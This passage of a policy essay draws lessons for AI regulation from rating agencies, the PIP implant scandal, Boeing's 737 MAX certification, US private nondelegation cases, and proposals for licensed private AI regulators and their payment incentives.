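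Reformers tried to change how rating agencies were paid, how they were chosen and how much legal weight their ratings carried. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required sellers to pay them up front. An agency's fee then depended less on pleasing the seller, but the seller could still take its next deal to another agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, an idea similar to the one in Gujarat. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never adopted an assignment system.

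The same act told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. This change leaves the conflict of interest in place but makes a lenient rating less valuable. California's legislators made a similar change when they reduced an AI audit from a protection against lawsuits to a piece of evidence.

### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies check many medical devices before sale. National governments authorise them, but each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) describes how the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system for silicone breast implants. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women had received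 them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

TÜV had concentrated on PIP's documents and procedures, and it announced its visits in advance. PIP's founder, whom a French court convicted of fraud in 2013, told police that staff hid the industrial silicone before TÜV arrived. PIP did not need to bribe TÜV or threaten to replace it, because the inspection method was weak enough for a determined manufacturer to defeat. Competition for clients may still help keep inspections weak, because a certifier that insists on surprise visits and laboratory tests will cost more and be less welcome than its rivals.

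Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. PIP had become insolvent (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). The European Court of Justice (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, and had to take the necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply.

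As Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left national courts to decide whether those people could claim compensation from the notified bodies. Some news reports described the decision less accurately, as a ruling that TÜV was not liable.

National courts have disagreed about TÜV's liability. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected similar claims. An appeal court overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, but after further appeals a Paris court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, although holding the certifier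 liable was her only practical route to compensation. People injured by AI could face the same problem if the law shielded certified developers and the certifiers owed them nothing.

European legislators tightened the rules for medical devices in 2017. The new regulation requires the certifier, called a notified body, to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices. The manufacturer still selects and pays the notified body.

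### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new American aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to examine everything, so for more than fifty years it has delegated some of the work to people outside the agency. Under a programme fully in place since 2009, large manufacturers appoint and manage these people. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of them, who judged its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

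The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, describes how the FAA delegated more of the aircraft's certification to Boeing over time. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents for MCAS, new software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

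Four of Boeing's representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Another asked in 2016 how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it did in both crashes. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and in several such cases no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

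The reporting lines made this silence more likely. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The newer programme put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to cut the number of questions the specialists received. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they failed to decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

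The committee's staff were writing for one party, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the programme's structure did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

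Delegation was only one cause of the crashes. Boeing was also rushing to compete with Airbus and misjudged how quickly pilots would react. Manufacturers did much of the certification work from 2010 to 2018, when US airlines had just one passenger death. The programme was meant to delegate work on familiar, low-risk designs so that the FAA could concentrate on new and critical ones, but the FAA also delegated much of the work on MCAS, which was new and critical.

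Public inspectors were also susceptible to pressure. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on rudder cables for the 737 MAX and lightning protection for another aircraft. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve Boeing's representatives individually and prohibited company supervisors from interfering with their work. These changes address the representatives' independence but cannot guarantee that FAA managers will listen to their reports.

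### Which safeguards might work for AI

Gujarat provides the only experimental evidence among these cases. The other three are disasters that investigators studied afterwards, so they cannot show how often similar arrangements work well. The best-supported reform is the combination that Duflo and colleagues tested, in which someone other than the company picks the inspector, pays a fee that covers the work and has a third party repeat some of the work without warning. The PIP case strengthens the argument for surprise visits and for testing the product as well as checking the paperwork. The Boeing case suggests that inspectors also need to be able to report directly to the regulator, although this evidence comes from a single, complicated failure.

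Auditors in Gujarat reported nearly three in ten readings falsely, despite qualification requirements, rotation and the threat of losing their licences. The threat had little effect because nobody routinely checked their figures. This is a problem for any proposal in which private AI regulators compete for clients and the government promises to remove the lax ones, because the government would need its own evidence of which regulators are lax.

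Such evidence is harder to obtain for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, auditors and backcheckers measured the same substances at the same outlets by the same methods, and the law set numerical limits. If two competent teams test whether an AI model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, one team may find a dangerous ability that the other misses, because the first team wrote better instructions for the model, gave it better software tools or spent longer. The difference would not show that either team had been dishonest. A bonus for matching a second team's result could also encourage auditors to run the usual tests and skip the unusual one that might reveal a problem.

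Other parts of the Gujarat reform don't require an agreed measure of danger. A public body could choose the auditor and pay from a common fund whatever the tests were. A second team could rerun a recorded test on the same version of a model to check whether the auditor had invented the result, and could verify that the company had taken the precautions it described. Random assignment would probably be less effective than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms audited hundreds of plants, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and few organisations can test them well. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would at an AI company, but a long assignment gives the auditor and the client more time to become close.

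As with the 737 MAX, a frontier AI company's own staff are likely to know about a new danger before any outsider does. An auditor with perfect incentives can still miss a problem that nobody mentions. The Boeing case therefore supports requiring AI companies to give regulators their worrying test results, and protecting employees who pass them on, regardless of who pays the auditor.

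## Court limits on private bodies writing public rules, 1935 to 2026

A government needs constitutional power to let private experts write or enforce safety rules. American courts limit this power through the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets a private body help a public authority make and apply rules but not take its place.

The limits on private rulemaking come from two parts of the US Constitution. It gives lawmaking power to Congress and the power to carry out the laws to the President, so neither can pass its power to a private company. It also forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has held that letting businesses regulate their competitors can violate that guarantee.

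### Poultry, coal and the test of control

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries. Once the President approved a code, breaking it was a crime. Prosecutors charged the Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, with violating the code for New York's live poultry trade, in part by selling an unfit chicken. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out their convictions. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress could not let trade associations make whatever laws they thought good for their industries. The President had to approve each code, but the act gave him almost no guidance on which ones to accept. Under the ruling, an official's approval of privately written rules is not enough if the legislature has not decided what the rules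 are for.

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a law with even less public control. If producers of more than two thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of more than half the miners agreed on maximum working hours, those hours applied to the other producers in the scheme without any official's approval. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rule were private competitors of those who had to obey it.

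Congress then passed a new coal law under which local boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The producers were as self-interested as they had been in 1936, but a public body could now overrule them. The federal government still relies on the decision. Its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and that the commission set the prices.

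Courts took from these cases the test of whether the private body "functions subordinately" to a public one. The test does not specify how much power the public body must have, or at what stage it must have it.

### The horseracing cases

The most important recent dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Each rule the Authority proposes goes out for public comment, and the FTC, which supervises the Authority, has 60 days to approve or reject it.

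At first the FTC could check only whether a rule was consistent with the act. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional because the private body had final say over the rules. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC a power copied from securities law, to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

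Courts have disagreed about the Authority's enforcement powers, which the Fifth Circuit struck down in July 2024. That October the Supreme Court let the law stay in force while the case continued (Howe, *Justices allow federal anti-doping horse racing law to stay in effect*). In June 2025 the justices told the appeals courts to reconsider their horseracing decisions in light of a new ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

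That ruling concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Telecom companies must pay into it every quarter, and a private nonprofit makes the financial projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to calculate their contributions. The Supreme Court found this arrangement lawful. The FCC appointed the nonprofit's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they took effect. The nonprofit made no policy and was, in the court's words, "just doing arithmetic". The decision confirmed the old test but applied it to an easy case, since projecting a fund's costs involves far less discretion than deciding how safe a product should be.

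The appeals courts reconsidered the horseracing law and disagreed again. The Sixth Circuit upheld all of it in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement" (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit again accepted the law's rulemaking provisions and again struck down its enforcement provisions, in an opinion by Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (*National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, 2026).

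If the Authority suspects a trainer of doping a horse, investigators working for it can demand her records, search her barn, charge her and fine her. She can then ask an FTC judge, and after that the FTC itself, to consider the case afresh. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the FTC or its judge suspends it, and a trainer who settles may never reach the FTC. Duncan held that the FTC's review comes too late, because the private body has already done everything people ordinarily mean by enforcing a law. He compared the scheme to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. The Authority can also ask a court to order someone to stop breaking the rules, and the statute gives the FTC no part in that decision before or after.

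The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the FTC can control enforcement through its power over the rules, for example by forbidding overbroad demands for records or perhaps by requiring the Authority to get permission before it sues. Duncan replied that the statute gives enforcement powers to the Authority, and that an agency cannot rewrite a statute by issuing a rule.

Sauer and colleagues also argue that the horse owners and trainers had to show that every possible use of the law was unconstitutional, because they challenged the law as a whole rather than its use in a particular case. The government's counterexample is a jockey who whips a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, but the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority has in effect made a recommendation.

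The government's example is a good reason not to strike down every enforcement power at once. Duncan's argument is stronger for searches, because a later decision cannot undo a search, and for lawsuits that the FTC has no clear statutory power to stop. Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review their defeat in the Sixth Circuit, according to the Court's docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). In August the government and the Authority asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision instead. The Fifth Circuit had already put its ruling on hold.

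The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that brokers must join to deal with the public, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the disciplinary case continue and did not finally decide whether the system was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the broker's appeal in 2025.

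FINRA's position is otherwise more secure than the horseracing Authority's. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause and take away all of FINRA's powers. Duncan cited these differences but expressed no view on whether FINRA is constitutional.

### What the cases mean for an AI standards body

Congress could probably let private experts draft safety tests for AI if an agency could reject or change the tests on policy grounds. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a private body's independent power to search a company's offices or shut down a model. The licensing powers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would raise these questions directly.

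Five of the horseracing Authority's nine board members come from outside the industry, and the act bars people with certain financial interests, such as a stake in a racehorse, from serving. The Fifth Circuit relied on these conflict-of-interest rules when it rejected the claim that competitors were regulating one another. An AI body with a majority of developers and no similar rules would be much closer to the coal producers whose power to regulate their competitors the Supreme Court struck down in 1936.

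A government that responds by appointing the board itself may turn the private body into a public one. The Supreme Court treats a corporation as part of the government if the government created it by a special law, to pursue public aims, and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. It has applied this test to Amtrak, the passenger railway. The directors of such a body may count as federal officers, whom the President, a court or the head of a department must appoint. The horseracing Authority avoided this result because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the act passed and it chooses its own directors.

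The federal separation of powers restricts Congress but not state legislatures, which must follow their own constitutions and the federal guarantee of due process. Texas courts are among the strictest on delegation to private bodies. In 1997 the state's supreme court struck down a programme in which a foundation of cotton growers taxed other growers to pay for killing boll weevils. The court listed eight factors for judging such schemes, including whether a state agency can meaningfully review the private body's actions, whether the people affected have a voice and whether the private body has a financial interest in the outcome.

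California's courts ask whether the legislature settled the basic policy and provided safeguards against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed the city of Alhambra to tie its firefighters' minimum pay to the average in the city and county of Los Angeles. Alhambra would have no say in future raises there, but Los Angeles had good reason to limit them because it had to pay its own firefighters. The case involved public employers, so it is only a rough guide to private standards. Still, the reasoning favours a standard that many people use for other purposes over one that a certifier writes only for clients who want protection from lawsuits.

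### Dated editions and future editions

A legislature can adopt a private standard statically or dynamically. Under static adoption, the law names one dated edition, so legislators can read exactly what they are voting for. Under dynamic adoption, the law refers to the standard "as amended from time to time", so each new edition takes effect without another vote.

Dynamic adoption is legally risky when the standard is compulsory, because the private body can then change people's duties on its own. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court considered a statute that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code. The court held that legislators who wanted a rule from the code should copy it into a bill and pass it in the ordinary way. Modern courts readily accept references to an existing edition, but many still reject or avoid references to future ones. The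 regulations on incorporation by reference limit federal agencies to the approved edition of a document.

Some dynamic references do survive. Many states, for example, let only graduates of accredited medical schools apply for a medical licence, and the accrediting body can change its criteria. Courts have tended to allow this because accreditors write their criteria for the whole profession rather than to exercise a power the state gave them. New FASB standards also bind companies automatically, but the safeguard is the SEC's power to reject them.

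This is awkward for people who favour private AI standards because experts can update them quickly. Suppose an expert body revises its tests for frontier models every six months. If a statute names the January 2027 edition, the law will be six editions out of date by the end of January 2030. If the statute adopts all future editions, the latest tests will always apply to developers, but the experts will be writing law.

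The usual compromise is to have an agency approve each revision. In the example, if the agency took 60 days, the FTC's deadline for horseracing rules, each edition would take effect two months late. The law would then be up to date for four months out of every six, far better than under static adoption.

Agencies do not always move that fast. The horseracing Authority submitted its 2026 budget in September 2025, and the FTC approved it in April 2026, more than three months after the budget year began, according to Daily Racing Form's *FTC approves 2026 HISA budget* (2026). Government shutdowns had interrupted the work, and reviewing a budget is different from reviewing a safety rule. But if approving each AI standard took seven months, developers would spend those months following an edition that the experts had already replaced.

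Changing a rule can take much longer than approving one. The FTC must complete its own public rulemaking to amend a horseracing rule, and the old rule may apply until then. The challengers argued that this delay left people subject to a private body's policy. Duncan answered that the FTC could postpone a new rule's starting date. An AI law could address the delay more directly by letting the agency suspend a standard immediately, for a limited time, while it considers a replacement.

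The doctrine mostly concerns an agency's formal powers. An agency with full power to change a standard may lack the staff to understand it, and so may approve whatever the private body submits, much as the FAA approved MCAS without fully understanding Boeing's safety assessments. Such a system could pass the constitutional test even if the private body controls the standard in practice.

### Free access to standards with legal force

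Many standards bodies own the copyright in their standards and fund their work partly by selling copies. Once a standard affects legal rights, people may have to pay to read the law.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the European Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a European harmonised standard written by a private body. James Elliott had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the builder spent more than €1.5 million on repairs after the floors and ceilings cracked. Its claim depended partly on the harmonised standard for such stone, so Ireland's supreme court asked the European court whether it could interpret the standard. The court held that the standard was "part of EU law" because the European Commission had requested it, supervised its preparation and published a reference to it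 in the EU's Official Journal. The judges added that the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding a dispute over a private contract.

Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the European Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this interest outweighed the commercial one. The court did not decide whether copyright protected the standards, so the ruling gives people a right to obtain them from the Commission but does not clearly allow anyone to republish them.

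The toy standards were formally voluntary, since a manufacturer could prove in another way that its toys were safe, although this might be slower and more expensive. The court still treated the standards as law because following them brought a presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act bring the same presumption, so the court's reasoning should apply to them too.

American courts have reached similar results for different reasons. Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, posted the building codes of two small towns, which had adopted a private organisation's model code. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), a divided Fifth Circuit held that once the towns had enacted the model code, anyone could copy it as their law. ASTM, a large standards organisation, and two other publishers later sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posted standards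 governments had incorporated into law. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, more cautious than the Fifth Circuit, left the copyrights in place but held that posting these standards free of charge was "fair use". The publishers had not shown that years of free posting had seriously hurt their sales.

In 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, which runs a commercial website of building codes, to take down ASTM standards while the case continued. ASTM appealed. The American rulings concern standards that governments had written into law, and it is less clear whether they extend to a standard that only helps a company defend itself in court.

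Standards bodies argue that without sales they would have to rely more on industry money, which could make them less independent. That worry is reasonable, but an AI standards body could avoid the problem with public money or a compulsory levy like the one that funds FASB. Not every test question needs to be public, since a developer could train its model on published questions and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. A public standard could describe what the tests measure and what counts as passing while the questions stay secret. The people affected would then have to trust whoever checks the questions.

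### Voluntary certificates with legal benefits

The nondelegation doctrine applies most strongly when a private body makes a rule that people must obey. Supporters of voluntary certification can reply that nobody has to seek a certificate, and that a developer without one remains under the ordinary law.

In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court held that a nominally voluntary coal scheme was in fact compulsory because the penalty for staying out was so large. The law imposed a 15% tax on coal sales and refunded nine tenths of it to producers who joined, so on $100 of coal an outsider paid $15 and a member paid $1.50. An AI certificate could become compulsory in a similar way if developers could not get insurance or government contracts without one. There is much less concern if certification brings only benefits that developers can easily do without.

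A certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits also affects people who never agreed to the scheme. Under an affirmative defence like the one in the first version of SB 813, California's 2025 bill, a person injured by a certified AI system could lose her claim because of a private body's standard. In practice, that body would decide how much care the developer owed her. The bill gave the Attorney General only limited control over the private bodies' plans, which would have made this arrangement harder to defend.

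A serious counterargument is that legislatures have wide power to change negligence law and have often limited what injured people can recover. If California's legislators can restrict a type of claim themselves, they can arguably restrict it for companies that meet a condition. But if the condition is meeting a standard, elected legislators leave part of the decision about which claims fail to whoever writes that standard. Courts would probably consider how closely the statute defined the required level of safety, whether a public agency could reject the standard, and whether the certifier profited from granting certificates. No appellate court appears to have decided such a case about AI.

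Ohio's cybersecurity law is easier to defend, even though it refers to future editions of private frameworks. Legislators chose the frameworks by name, other organisations use them for their own purposes, and a court decides whether a company conformed. The children's privacy programmes are even easier to defend because the FTC approves their guidelines and every later change.

A rebuttable presumption gives the private body less power than a complete defence. When an audit is only relevant evidence, as in the version of SB 813 that became law, the auditor gives an opinion, much as an expert witness does, so the doctrine has little to restrict.

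## Proposals for licensed private regulators of AI, 2019 to 2024

The court cases leave the most room for private bodies whose certification is optional. The best-known academic proposal for private regulation of AI would instead require every AI company to hire a private regulator. Clark and Hadfield (2020) called this arrangement a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, first released in December 2019. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, was also affiliated with OpenAI.

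Clark and Hadfield began with the gap in money and talent between technology companies and government. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 fiscal year, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. Most people who designed regulations worked for governments, and few were engineers. Clark and Hadfield argued that the prospect of profit would draw investors and engineers into inventing better ways to regulate, which would help regulation keep pace with AI. They imagined OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to form a start-up that sold regulatory services.

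### How a regulatory market would work

Clark and Hadfield's worked example concerns commercial drones that use AI to interpret what their cameras see. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that the change looks trivial to a person, yet the AI misreads it. In one demonstration, a system that had correctly labelled a picture of a panda became almost certain, after such a change, that it showed a gibbon. A regulatory market would deal with this risk in five steps:

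1. A government agency sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often attacks on drones succeed, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences to act as regulators. Each must show the agency that its methods achieve the outcome, and the agency licenses several of them.
3. Every drone maker must hire a licensed regulator and pay its fees, but may choose which one and may switch later.
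4. The regulator sets its own requirements for its clients and enforces them. It might, for example, test each client's AI against a collection of attacks that it keeps secret.
5. The agency audits the results, partly by attacking drones itself. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The same regulator could hold licences in several countries, with each country setting its own required outcomes. A company could then meet every country's requirements by hiring one regulator, and the governments would not have to agree on common rules.

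### Why not use existing standards bodies?

Organisations such as ISO and the IEEE, a large engineering association, were already writing AI standards in 2019, but Clark and Hadfield thought these bodies could not regulate AI alone. Companies may ignore their standards. Their committees work by voting and consensus, and many members are volunteers whose employers will be affected by the standards. The public influences them only indirectly, through companies' concern for their reputations. The bodies compete to have an industry adopt their standards, but the competition ends once one standard wins, and the winning body then has little reason to improve it.

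In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023, revised 2026) also criticised the standards themselves. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, a business sets objectives such as fairness, assesses its systems' impact and keeps records, but it decides for itself what counts as fair and how to measure it. A business could therefore follow the standard carefully and still know little about how safe its system needs to be.

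Hadfield and Clark's deeper objection to private standard-setting is that governments should settle questions on which people disagree, such as what makes a hiring algorithm fair. Private engineers could write standards for riverboat steam boilers without much public oversight because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Adding consumer groups to the standards committees would not satisfy Hadfield and Clark, because voters still could not remove the people making the decisions.

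Hadfield and Clark's claim that standards of this kind are closed to public comment is too broad, because American national standards are open to it. Their complaint about price is fairer. They paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards ISO had produced by summer 2022, on condition that they did not share them.

In a regulatory market, the government would set the outcomes that regulation must achieve, and private regulators would decide how to achieve them. An AI company would have to hire a regulator and obey it, but could choose which one. The regulator could impose fines, demand audits and revoke a company's licence to operate. A legislature would have to pass a statute creating the scheme and a public agency to run it. In the United States, the private regulators' powers to punish would also face the objection that the Fifth Circuit raised against the horseracing Authority, unless the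 public agency controlled how they were used.

### Competition to be lenient

A drone maker choosing between two regulators has reason to prefer the less demanding one, so regulators would face the same pressure to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors and the credit rating agencies. Clark and Hadfield discussed the rating agencies at length and cited research by Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker on Standard & Poor's, which had hurt its reputation by withdrawing ratings that contained errors. The agency recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

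Clark and Hadfield propose that every licensed regulator must achieve the same outcome, so regulators can compete only on cost and efficiency. Suppose the government allows one successful attack per 10,000 drone flights. One regulator achieves this with tests costing $100,000 per client. Another invents a method that achieves it for $60,000, and so deserves to win clients. A third charges $20,000, but its clients suffer five successful attacks per 10,000 flights. After a million flights by those clients, the government would expect about 500 successful attacks instead of the permitted 100, and could revoke the third regulator's licence.

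Licensing private regulators works if the government agency overseeing them can count the failures, trace them to a regulator and credibly threaten to punish it. Clark and Hadfield drew the last condition from the history of credit ratings, where so many financial rules relied on the main rating agencies that a threat to withdraw their approved status was hard to believe. The same could happen in AI if two regulators served the whole industry. They suggested limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy for companies to switch, for instance by requiring the old regulator to hand over its test results.

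Clark and Hadfield also expected that a government would find it easier to oversee five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies. That advantage depends on there being many companies, and there are so few frontier developers that an agency might have to oversee as many regulators as companies. Clark and Hadfield recognised that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, they can hardly support several competing regulators.

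Clark and Hadfield's closest real example is the market for legal services in England and Wales, where a public board has approved and supervised the bodies that regulate lawyers since 2007. There were nine of these bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote. A lawyer could in theory move to a better regulator, but each one covers a particular profession, such as solicitors or barristers, so switching would mean retraining. As a result, the regulators have competed little, and they have mostly kept their old methods. The example therefore gives little evidence on whether competition makes regulators inventive or lenient.

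Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about a programme for medical devices. A manufacturer hires one private auditor, and the authorities in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the auditor's report. Officials check the auditors' work, partly by observing audits in progress. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that companies like having one audit instead of five, but not that the audits are strict. Clark and Hadfield said it was too early to judge. The governments also write the standards in this programme, so the auditors have less freedom than private regulators in a regulatory market would.

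### When the outcome is a rare catastrophe

The answer to the leniency problem fails for the harms that most worry people about frontier AI. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator together have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon designed by AI, and the clients of a lax regulator have a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90% chance. An official who initially thought a regulator equally likely to be strict or lax would, after ten clean years, still put the chance that it was lax at about 48%.

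The official would learn much more from a catastrophe, but by then the regulator would have failed at its main task. Before that, a lax regulator could offer cheaper and easier service for ten years. Its clients would notice the savings immediately, while the government would see no difference between its results and those of a stricter regulator.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example, and propose testing models for the risk rather than waiting for attacks. Under their plan, a government would license companies that specialise in red-team testing, and every frontier developer would have to hire one by a set date. A public group of experts would decide which companies deserved a licence by asking whether their work "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant and revise their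 view as they learned more.

This is a sensible way to handle the risk, but the government would then judge regulators by expert opinion of their methods instead of by the harm their clients cause. If two red-teaming companies both satisfied the experts, but one searched less thoroughly in ways the experts could not detect, that company could charge less and attract more clients, so regulators would again compete by lowering quality. To limit this, the government would need people who understood the tests about as well as the regulators did. Hadfield and Clark accept that a regulatory market would reduce the government's need for technical staff without removing it.

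An agency could instead send its own testers to attack models that the private regulators had approved, as in the drone example, and count how often they succeeded. This is probably the best way to rescue the original scheme. Successful attacks would happen more often than catastrophes, so the agency could identify a regulator that did almost nothing without waiting for a disaster.

It is hard to choose a measure that closely tracks the real danger. A 2024 Chinese technical standard, which Hadfield and Clark describe, requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should. An agency can easily check those figures. But a model could pass and still help an attacker who phrased a request in an unusual way, and private regulators competing on price would have little reason to test anything beyond the official questions.

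Assigning regulators to companies at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would remove most of the regulators' incentive to be lenient. It would also remove the competition for clients that Clark and Hadfield expected to produce better methods of regulation.

### How to pay the regulators

A government might reward regulators for good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model from evolutionary game theory to examine which rewards would help. In the model, players mostly copy whoever is doing better than they are and occasionally try something else at random.

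The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first chooses to be thorough or cursory. Being thorough costs one unit of money and, in the main example, gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching a company that neglects safety. A cursory regulator catches nobody. The companies see which kind of regulator they have and then race one another to bring a new AI system to market. A company can always take precautions, never take them, or take them only when its regulator is thorough. In the main example, a company without precautions works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that makes it lose all its winnings. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

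Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under a "bounty", a regulator earns money only by catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" incentive, every regulator receives a payment but loses it if an unsafe company gets past. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's gain or loss works out like this:

| How the companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, cursory regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, cursory regulator |
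|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies can learn to behave well only under a thorough regulator. Once they do, a regulator paid by bounty has nobody to catch and earns nothing from the good tools it paid for. It then does better by becoming cursory, and the companies go back to neglecting safety. A larger bounty would not help, since a regulator that deters all its clients never collects it. The vigilant incentive instead pays the regulator for a clean record, and a cursory regulator loses the money when its clients misbehave.

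The vigilant incentive works in this situation only if the payment is greater than *c*/(1 − *p*²), where *c* is the extra cost of being thorough and *p* is the chance that a cursory regulator catches an unsafe company. If cursory regulators catch no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If they catch half of them, it must be more than a third larger than that cost, because a cursory regulator will sometimes keep the money by luck.

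Bova and colleagues worked out how the two populations would behave over time and found that the bounty made almost no difference. Regulators stayed cursory, and companies behaved as if there were no regulatory market. The vigilant incentive made many regulators thorough and many companies safe, but not all of them. When every company is safe, a cursory regulator earns more than a thorough one (first row of the table), so some regulators become complacent and unsafe behaviour returns.

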